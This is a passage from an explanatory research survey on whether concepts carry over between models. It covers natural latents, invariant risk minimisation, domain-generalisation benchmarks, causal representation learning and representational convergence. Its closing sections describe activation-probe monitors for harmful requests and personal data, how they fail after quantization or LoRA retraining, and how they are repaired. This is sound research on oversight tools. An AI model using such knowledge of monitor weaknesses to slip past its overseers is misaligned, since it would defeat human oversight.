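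| Chance that the reports disagree | Gács–Körner, bits | Mutual information, bits | Wyner, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

If the two reports disagree 0.5% of the time, nothing is exactly redundant, but each report still predicts the other almost perfectly. Useful guarantees therefore almost always come from the approximate version.

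For some data, an approximate natural latent is easy to find but doesn't settle any particular event. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that once you have seen either the mirror or the person's skin, you learn nothing more about the temperature from seeing the other. The temperature explains why the two agree, but you still don't know what it is. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this stochastic, and they wanted to prove that whenever one exists, there is also a definite one, which each part of the data nearly determines. In this example, the definite latent is whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

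They withdrew their 2025 proof after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new one, described in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The proof checker Lean confirmed that the definite latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Other people soon reduced the constant to 96, showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95, and proved a version for any number of parts. If the stochastic latent has an error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 gives a bound of 1.77 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no event. A factor of 96 lowers the bound to 0.096 bits.

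### When the predictions only nearly agree

The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of the data. Wentworth and Lorell had shown the risk of relaxing that requirement in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a channel receives a random million-bit message and outputs another million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the message, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion.

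Alice has a natural latent, the message, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. It carries a million bits about the data. For Bob, the input and output are almost independent, so his natural latent is a constant, which carries no information about the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in each direction, which is small compared with the million bits in Alice's latent.

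Readers disputed how much this matters. One argued that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds despite the small divergence, and that two systems trained on slightly different data probably wouldn't differ in this way. Another thought that a short, decisive experiment should be able to change a scientist's concepts. Someone also suggested that a realistic agent would keep "copy" and "noise" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent. This seems the most useful reply for translation, because Alice and Bob agree completely about what each hypothesis predicts.

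Wentworth and Lorell's partial repair is to construct the latent by redrawing each part of the data at random from its probabilities given the rest. In the channel example, Alice and Bob still disagree about how likely each value of the new latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. The latent therefore keeps its meaning better than its probability. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a test for an agent that is unsure which of several models is right. If a latent is natural in the weighted average of the models whatever weights the agent uses, it is approximately natural in each model.

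### How to divide the data

Alice and Bob must also divide the data into the same parts, because different divisions can give different natural latents even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose two jars are filled independently, and each has a top report and a bottom report. If one part is the two top reports and the other is the two bottom reports, the natural latent is the contents of both jars. If each part is instead the two reports on one jar, the parts are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

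A concept also has no guarantee if only one part of the data records it. Suppose Alice's model includes a crack in the top sampling tube, which makes some of the top samples cloudy. Bob can treat that cloudiness as random and use the liquid alone to explain why the reports agree, so nothing in his latent needs to correspond to the crack. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader observed that people often care about things that data from typical sensors don't determine. This is a serious restriction for goals, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

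### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers models with many latent variables, each relevant to a different part of the data. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

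Suppose there are four reports, two on each of two jars from the same country. Each report gives the country, the jar's contents and a random remark, each with two equally likely values. The best system has one notebook for the country, with all four tags; one for each jar's contents, with two tags; and one for each remark, with one tag. A question about one report then takes 3 bits, and a question about both reports on the first jar takes 4. The answers contain exactly this much information, so the condensation is perfect. If everything were in a single notebook, every question would take 7 bits.

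No exact natural latent covers all four reports. They all record the country, but the country doesn't explain why the two reports on the first jar agree about its contents. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that a natural latent corresponds to a condensation with one shared notebook. It also describes Eisenstat's result that any two perfect condensations agree about each notebook when we combine it with every notebook that has all of its tags plus others.

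The combination is necessary. Suppose one country mostly exports water and the other mostly exports oil. One model might record the first jar's contents as "water" or "oil", while another might record them as "the country's main export" or "something else". Neither notebook determines the other, but anyone who also has the country notebook can convert between them. "The first jar holds water" therefore keeps its meaning, although in the second model it depends on two latents together. The statement also keeps its probability, because the reports determine it.

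The theory becomes harder to apply when the condensation isn't perfect. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes conditions under which the latents of two models nearly match one to one. In his example, there are many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice. For the latents to match, every die has to affect enough of the observations, and no two dice may affect nearly the same set. He considers these conditions too strict for many natural cases. In a picture of a tree, we may need to see a branch to work out the tree's overall shape, so information about the two is hard to separate. For a random walk, he expects each latent in one model to depend on a few latents in another rather than match just one. An event could still be translated between such models, but the agent would have to assemble it from several latents.

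### Experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether separately trained systems share natural latents. In the closest experiment, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained a system to compress images for pairs of computer vision tasks. It has one channel for information that both tasks need and a separate channel for each task. Their design comes from the same branch of information theory as Wyner's measure, and they too had to balance competing errors. But they trained a single system to separate shared information from the rest, whereas the theorem concerns two models that nobody designed to match.

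Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks converge on similar internal representations as a reason to expect shared concepts, but the evidence doesn't show that these concepts are natural latents. In the discussion of their paper, one of them warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused". The two were still working on the underlying theory of agents and planned to turn to applications later.

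## Can a learner find stable relations by comparing data sources?

Natural latents come from comparing parts of one dataset. A learner can also compare whole datasets, such as records from several hospitals or photographs from several countries, and keep only the relations that hold in all of them. Machine-learning papers call each data source an environment or a domain. Researchers hope that a relation found in every known source will also hold in the next one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, compare this to physics, where apples and planets obey the same equations, so "chances are that gravitation is a thing".

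### What stays fixed when the source changes

Suppose a program has to predict whether a jar holds oil (Y) from whether its contents look cloudy (X). In the first warehouse, half the jars hold oil and half hold water. Oil is cloudy with probability 0.4 and water with probability 0.2. Other warehouses can differ from this one in three ways:

- Covariate shift changes P(X) but keeps P(Y given X). For example, a buyer picks jars by appearance, so that 60% of them are cloudy.
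- Label shift changes P(Y) but keeps P(X given Y). For example, a warehouse stocks 80% oil.
- Concept shift keeps neither. For example, the supplier starts to filter the oil, so that only a tenth of it is cloudy.

| Warehouse | P(oil) | P(cloudy) | P(oil given cloudy) | P(cloudy given oil) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| after covariate shift | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
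| after label shift | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| after concept shift | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

"The jar holds oil" means the same thing in every row, but its probability changes under both covariate shift and label shift. The methods in this section look for a conditional probability that stays fixed, usually P(Y given X) for well-chosen clues. This is a weaker requirement than keeping both an event's meaning and its probability fixed. If "oil", "cloudy" and "oil and cloudy" all kept their probabilities, P(oil given cloudy) would stay fixed too. But under covariate shift, P(oil given cloudy) stays fixed while the other three probabilities change.

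The methods also take the meaning of Y as given, because someone supplies the labels. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, discuss people who label sentences as offensive or not and often disagree. If we treat each person as a data source, P(offensive given the sentence) changes from one source to the next. These people probably use "offensive" for different events, but the data would look the same if they shared a meaning and some made more mistakes. Comparing sources can show that a relation has changed, but not whether the meaning or the probability changed.

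The direction of causation often determines which conditional probability stays fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students. One recalls researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that P(Y given X) is often stable when X causes Y and often changes when X is an effect of Y. For example, oil makes a jar cloudy, so P(oil given cloudy) changes whenever the stock of jars changes. The other student replies that most image labels come from people who look at the picture first, so the picture causes the label. When an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result, however, the tumour causes both the image and the label.

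### Testing every set of predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this link between causes and stability into a procedure. If a set of predictors contains all the direct causes of Y, the way Y depends on them stays the same when something changes the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

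1. Choose a set of predictors, starting with the empty set.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts Y from them, using the data from all sources together.
3. Calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the actual values of Y and the predicted ones.
4. Test whether the residuals have the same average and the same spread in every source, and reject the set if they don't.
5. Repeat this for every other set, then return only the predictors that belong to all the accepted sets.

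Suppose the temperature of a room, Y, equals the heater's output plus random draughts with a variance of 1. A thermometer measures Y with an error that also has a variance of 1. The heater's output has a variance of 1 in one building and 4 in another. The table shows the best formula for each building and the variance of its residuals, with every quantity measured from its average.

| Predictors | First building | Second building | Result |
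| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | variance 2 | variance 5 | rejected |
| heater | heater output, variance 1 | heater output, variance 1 | accepted |
| thermometer | 0.67 × reading, variance 0.67 | 0.83 × reading, variance 0.83 | rejected |
| both | half of each, variance 0.5 | half of each, variance 0.5 | accepted |

Only the heater is in both accepted sets, so the procedure returns it. A formula that also used the thermometer would predict better in these two buildings but would fail in a third building with a worse thermometer.

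If each test wrongly rejects a good set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the procedure returns no predictor from outside the true set. This is because the true set passes its test with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing sets can't contain anything outside it. The guarantee holds even with very few sources, because the procedure may return no predictors. If the two buildings were identical, for example, the empty set would pass and the intersection would be empty.

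Peters and colleagues also identified interventions that are enough to reveal all the direct causes when the relations are linear and the noise follows bell curves. Experimenters can either run a separate experiment on each predictor, setting it to something other than its usual average, or run a single experiment that disturbs all the predictors at once by random amounts. In yeast data, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when experimenters had knocked out other genes, so the empty set of predictors failed. Once Peters and colleagues took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, they could no longer detect a difference.

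The procedure becomes slow as predictors are added, since 20 predictors form more than a million sets. It also requires the noise in Y to be the same everywhere. If the second building were draughtier, the procedure would reject even the heater. Finally, it needs meaningful variables to choose from. A photograph doesn't supply these, because no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow.

### Learning the predictors as well

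Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that works on raw data such as photographs. In their example, a program is trained to tell cows from camels, but most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The program learns to recognise the landscape, so it fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, pools the photographs and minimises the average error, even if that means relying on the landscape. Keeping the two countries' photographs separate shows that the relation between cows and grass varies.

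Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns a representation Φ, which turns each photograph into a few numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in source e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every source.

For the usual measures of error, this means that the average of Y for a given value of Φ is the same in all sources. If 70% of the animals with a certain score are cows in one country, 70% of those with that score must be cows in the other. Only the average has to match, so Y can vary more around it in one source, such as a draughtier building, than in another.

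The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ gives the prediction directly and w is a number that multiplies it. If making w slightly larger or smaller than 1 would reduce the error in some source, the slope of that source's error at w = 1 isn't zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

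Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its label, except that the colour disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in the first training source, 10% in the second and 90% in the test source. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in all three sources, while colour is more accurate than shape in training and much less accurate in the test.

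| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| colour alone, in theory | 85% | 10% |
| shape alone, in theory | 75% | 75% |

IRM learned to rely little on colour, although nobody had programmed it to ignore it. Checking events one at a time would not have been enough, because "the image is red" has the same meaning and a probability of about one half in all three sources, and only its relation to the label changes.

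### How many sources are enough?

Two training sources were enough here because colour is a single, simple clue. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied what happens with more clues. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every source, while the relation varies for the others. They assumed unlimited data from each source, so any failure comes from the method itself.

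When the observations are a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more sources than varying features. Otherwise it generally relies on some of the varying features. Suppose each photograph has a greenness score and a brightness score, both with the same spread everywhere. In one country, cows average 1 for greenness and 3 for brightness, and in another they average 3 and 1. Camels average the negatives of these numbers. Each score is more useful in one country than in the other, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both, so it looks like a stable clue, and using it lowers the training error. In a third country where cows average −1 on both scores, the sum would indicate the wrong animal. Adding a training source where cows average 1 on both would solve the problem, because no combination of the two scores is equally informative in all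 three training sources. But a photograph can have thousands of such features, and few datasets have that many sources.

When the mixture isn't linear, even having more sources than features may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs typical of the training sources and all the features everywhere else. When there are many varying features, almost no training data falls outside the typical region, so the penalty is tiny and the predictor looks nearly perfect. In a sufficiently different source, almost all inputs fall outside that region, and the predictor behaves as if ordinary training had produced it. If the varying features have also reversed their relation to the label, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training would find it.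 Still, the result removes the guarantee in the situation IRM was meant for, and an agent can create that situation by acting in ways that none of its data sources include.

Another weakness of the practical version of IRM is that its penalty checks only one number for each source. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles in the coloured-digits test, making colour the stable clue and shape the unstable one. The method's failures were clearest in these cases.

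### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who proposed IRM, soon tested it against its rivals in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with several sources each. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one source at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 neural networks to cover nine methods, three ways of choosing each method's settings and several repetitions.

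No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table compares ordinary training with IRM.

| Data used to choose the settings | All datasets: ordinary, IRM | Coloured digits: ordinary, IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| held back from the training sources | 67.0%, 66.0% | 52.0%, 51.8% |
| each training source left out in turn | 63.8%, 62.9% | 34.2%, 36.3% |
| taken from the test source | 68.9%, 69.2% | 58.5%, 70.2% |

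The figures for coloured digits are averages over all three choices of hidden source, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 17.1% and 66.9%. IRM has a large lead only when the researchers choose its settings using data from the test source. This makes sense because settings that make the program ignore colour lower its accuracy on the training sources, so anyone who chooses by that accuracy will reject them. A learner facing a new source has no test data to choose with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

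### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Zhu and colleagues suggest why ordinary training is so hard to beat. In the standard image benchmarks, one classifier suits every source, since a dog is labelled a dog in both photographs and sketches. They prove that information about the source can reduce the error by no more than the probability that the best classifier with this information disagrees with the best one without it. If a single classifier is best for every source, that probability is 0. But suppose half the people labelling a sentence always call it offensive and the other half never do. Any program that ignores who is labelling will be wrong half the time, while one that uses this information can always be right. For such cases they recommend giving the program information about the source, which means giving up the search for a relation that holds across all sources.

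Better tuning has also helped ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which an improved version, ERM++, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, the best of the older methods it compares. However, SAGM looks for solutions that small changes to the network's weights don't disturb, and doesn't test for stable conditional probabilities.

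The largest recent comparison covers programs that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks. The table gives average accuracies. Those for the two action tasks come from networks using all three kinds of input.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test source |
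| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| sentiment in speech | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which seems too harsh for the kitchen and motor tasks. But the best results on these four tasks come from three different methods, and one that does well on kitchens comes last on motors, below ordinary training, so someone with a new task wouldn't know which to choose.

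Many current systems start from a network already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, which makes comparisons between data sources harder to interpret. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely such a network associated each test image with its correct label before any further training. After further training, accuracy was close to zero on the images with the weakest associations and nearly perfect on those with the strongest. Every method they tested did poorly on the weakly associated images, and the newest methods did no better there than older ones. So a system may score well on a "new" source because its network had already learned to recognise those images, rather than because comparing sources revealed a stable relation.

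One way to separate the two effects is to freeze the pretrained network and train only what comes after it. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) does this and reports average gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on another DomainBed dataset and 3.1 on a third, which is some of the better evidence that the training objective can matter. However, ordinary training reaches only 62.2% on PACS in this setup, compared with 85.7% in the original DomainBed study, which trained the whole network, so the choice of features made a much bigger difference than the choice of objective.

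Comparing sources works best when the misleading clue is simple and changes strongly between sources, as colour does, and less well for the subtle differences in DomainBed, according to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). Even for coloured digits, IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank in its experiments from 3 points with 500 training images to 1 point with 2,000. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports significant gains in medical data only when the misleading clue was extremely strong. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) argue that wrong labels make ordinary training rely more on misleading clues, so switching 25% of the labels in the coloured-digits test favoured IRM. They suspect that ordinary training suffers less from such clues in practice.

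### Recovering the hidden variables

In causal representation learning, a more ambitious approach, researchers try to recover all the hidden variables behind the data and how they affect each other. They study which variables are identifiable, meaning that any two models that fit the data and satisfy the assumptions must agree on them.

Suppose two sensors in a greenhouse each record a different mixture of temperature and humidity. If temperature and humidity vary independently and follow bell curves with the same spread, many pairs of hidden variables explain the readings equally well, including "temperature plus humidity" and "temperature minus humidity". As with the two kinds of water that behaved alike, a learner can't tell from these data which pair is right. It can tell if it also has data from a second source where someone changed only the heating, because only temperature varies differently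 there.

Even then, the data don't show the learner which of its two variables people call temperature, or whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the sensors respond non-linearly, the learner may recover only a one-to-one rescaling of temperature, such as its cube. This does little harm to an event like "the temperature is above 20°C", which keeps its meaning because it still corresponds to one of the variables being above or below some value. It also keeps its probability in each source, because both models describe the same data. Someone still has to identify the variable and the threshold, but a few labelled examples should be enough.

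Theorists have proved identifiability under various combinations of assumptions. The table lists some of those that *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys.

| Assumption about the hidden variables or the mixing | Interventions |
| --- | --- |
| linear effects with bell-curve noise, any non-linear mixing | one variable at a time, without knowing which |
| effects of any form, smooth and reversible mixing | unknown |
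| linear mixing | several variables at once, without knowing which |
| the same case observed before and after the change | random and unknown |

How much the learner recovers depends on the type of intervention. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. For example, a machine might hold the humidity at a random level regardless of the temperature. A soft intervention only changes how the variable responds to those causes. With soft interventions, a recovered variable may still be mixed with its causes, so the learner's "humidity" might include some temperature. The event "the humidity is above 60%" then can't be defined using that variable alone, although it may be definable using the learner's humidity and temperature variables together.

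Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and at least one intervention for each hidden variable. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that, for linear mixtures, the number of interventions has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables, and it gives error bounds for limited data. Each intervention can affect several variables at once, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance which ones. With ten experiments, there are 1,024 possible combinations of experiments that could affect a given variable, enough in principle to tell a thousand variables apart. The learner recovers the variables, the network of causes, the mixture and the targets of each intervention.

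Identifying variables doesn't always allow an agent to predict the results of its actions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that if each intervention acts on a single hidden variable, all the representations that the theorems leave open predict interventions correctly. Without that condition, they may not. An agent whose actions change several things at once, as opening a greenhouse window changes both temperature and humidity, would therefore have to check its recovered variables against the results of those actions too. The paper also argues that none of the representations the theorems leave open is more truly causal than the others, so calling one of them the real set of variables is arbitrary.

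## Do trained networks keep their representation of an event?

The identifiability theorems describe what a learner could recover under ideal assumptions. Researchers can also look inside networks that already exist. While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some pattern in them may go with an event such as "this request is harmful". The usual tool for finding the pattern is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

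score = w · x + b, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to choose a probe's weights. Developers use probes to watch for harmful requests or leaks of personal data, so they need to know whether a probe still works when the network or its inputs change.

### Four tests

Suppose a network reads reports on jars, half of which hold oil and half water, and computes two activations for each jar. The first, x₁, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1 for oil and −1 for water. The second, x₂, is noise. The best probe for oil then computes the score 2x₁. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that a random oil jar scores higher than a random water jar. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Before the network is retrained, this probe gives 0.92.

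| Test | Question | A change that makes the jar network fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| new probe | Can a freshly trained probe find the event? | x₁ becomes noise too |
| old probe | Does the old probe still separate the cases? | x₁ and x₂ swap roles |
| calibration | Are the old probe's probabilities still right? | x₁ rises by 1 for every jar |
| use | Does the network still act on the feature in the same way? | later layers stop reading x₁ |

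If x₁ rises by 1 for every jar, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But a jar with x₁ = 1 is now equally likely to hold oil or water, and the old probe still gives oil a probability of 0.88.

The new-probe and old-probe tests are evidence about meaning, because they check whether something in the network tracks the same labelled cases as before. The calibration test is about probability. The use test matters to a goal because, if the network's behaviour no longer depends on x₁, a probe can detect oil correctly while the network acts as if there were none.

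### Separately trained networks

The best-known claim that networks share representations comes from Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from text or from images. Their measure uses pairs of images and captions:

1. For each pair, find the k images that a vision network places closest to the pair's image.
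2. Find the k captions that a language network places closest to its caption.
3. Count the pairs that appear in both lists, divide by k, and average over all pairs.

Stronger language models overlapped more with vision models when the measurement used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated it for the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama and got 0.135. This means the two networks' lists of ten nearest neighbours shared between one and two items on average, compared with about 0.1 items by chance. When they drew the neighbours from 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a collection that large, the closest image to a photograph of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the closest caption describes the same model of car. The score is stable if k stays at 1% of the collection. Koepke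 and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Other re-tests differ on how much of the trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that wide networks get a positive score on some measures even when their activations are unrelated, and that deep networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to see what score chance would produce, then corrected for it. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and CKA, a measure that compares all distances at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

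*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction can remove a trend, because the chance level of the best-matching layers rises with the size of the network. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. The trend kept its sign when layers were chosen by position. The paper leaves open whether the whole geometry converges. It also examined the claim in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that large-scale structure converges, which is based on the shortest tree of links joining all the inputs. About 88% of the links that two networks' trees share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour result.

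The most recent re-test, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), compared 21 language models with the vision network DINOv3. The correlation between overlap and scores on the knowledge test MMLU was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. Overlap had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test. Overlap reached a little over 0.3 between good language and vision networks, compared with about 0.5 between two networks of the same type.

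These scores can't replace any of the four tests. High overlap makes it more likely that a new probe could find a broad event in both networks, but two networks could place every jar among the same neighbours while only one separates heavy water from ordinary water. A high score may not even reflect learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones.

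*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a theorem, under strict conditions, about networks that learn by matching related views of the same thing. If images and texts depict the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the two networks' representations are the same up to a rotation. A new probe can be trained equally well on either representation, but a probe trained on one can fail on the other, as happened when x₁ and x₂ swapped roles.

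### Translating between networks

If two networks' representations differ by something like a rotation, a translator could undo it. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes one trained for text encoders, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers. The translator never saw the same passage processed by both encoders. Like de Blanc's search for a link, its training rewards translations that return to where they started when translated back. For one pair of encoders, a translated list was closest to its true counterpart among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, was 0.80. A fairly high average doesn't guarantee correct matches, since an older matching method reached 0.70 but almost never picked out the right passage.

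Even when whole passages translate well between two networks, a probe trained on one may not work on the other. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) ran the old-probe test with a translator in between, moving probes between 30 pairs of language models from the Gemma, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families. The translators were fitted on neutral text without labels. More flexible translators matched the two networks' activations more closely, but the probes did not necessarily work better as a result. The paper recommends that anyone who still has the labelled examples should usually train a new probe instead.

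What carries over may also depend on the networks' design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts that tend to appear in the same texts clustered reliably in three of four models, while synonyms that look different in writing did so in only one. This suggests that some of the shared structure comes from which words occur together in training data, and that an event defined by meaning alone could carry over less well than one usually described in particular words.

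### The same network, a different dictionary

A probe tests for an event that someone has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. Defining an event by an entry in that dictionary would be convenient.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on one part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. The overlap was also low in several layers of three language models, and it was lower for a popular newer type of autoencoder than for an older one.

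The language model was identical each time, so its representations of events were unchanged, and a new probe would have found the same ones as before. The dictionary failed, much as an old probe does. One dictionary might have an entry for "water" where another has separate entries for "ordinary water" and "heavy water". A goal that refers to an entry by its number could therefore lose its meaning when someone reruns the autoencoder, even if the network hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

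### Comparing a network before and after training

Crosscoders extend the same technique to two networks by learning one dictionary for both. Each entry has a pair of directions, one for each network. A concept appears to be new if its direction in the old network has length zero, and shared if both directions have substantial length. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found two ways a shared concept can look new. The first arises because the standard training loss penalises the length of every direction. Suppose a concept has strength 0.1 in the old network and 1 in the new one, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times each direction's length. The best length is 0.9 for the new network and 0 for the old one, where any longer direction would add more to the penalty than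 it removes from the error. The crosscoder's dictionary therefore lists the concept as new, even though the old network already had it.

The other artefact is a split, where the old network may express a concept as a combination of two entries while the new network has a single entry for it. The penalty is no higher for this description than for one with a shared entry, so the crosscoder may learn it. Both artefacts make an event appear to fail the new-probe test in the old network, even though a probe trained on labelled examples could find it there.

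Later crosscoders replace the penalty on active entries with a limit on how many can be active. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses this limit to study networks retrained on narrow tasks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it to compare networks that different companies built, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 100 million matched pairs of activations. It also applies a form of the use test, strengthening some entries and watching the network's behaviour, because an entry with a plausible label might have no effect.

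### Old probes after retraining

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of old and new probes. Duan trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then altered the networks in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. Some alterations only stored the network's numbers less precisely (quantization). Others trained a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA adapter) to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal information. The table covers 2,520 combinations of network, property, alteration, layer and training sample.

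| Change | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| adapter on a quantized network | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How often probes had a large drop depended as much on the property they detected as on the change to the network. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a network should refuse. Duan suggests that a fine detail, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, may be encoded in a part of the activations that training easily disturbs. Some of his adapters were also trained to make the networks handle personal information differently.

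In 42 cases that Duan checked, a new probe trained on the altered network recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the old probe had lost. Usually the network still represented the event, and the old probe failed because that representation had moved. Duan also repaired old probes without using labels. He ran the same prompts through both versions of the network, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

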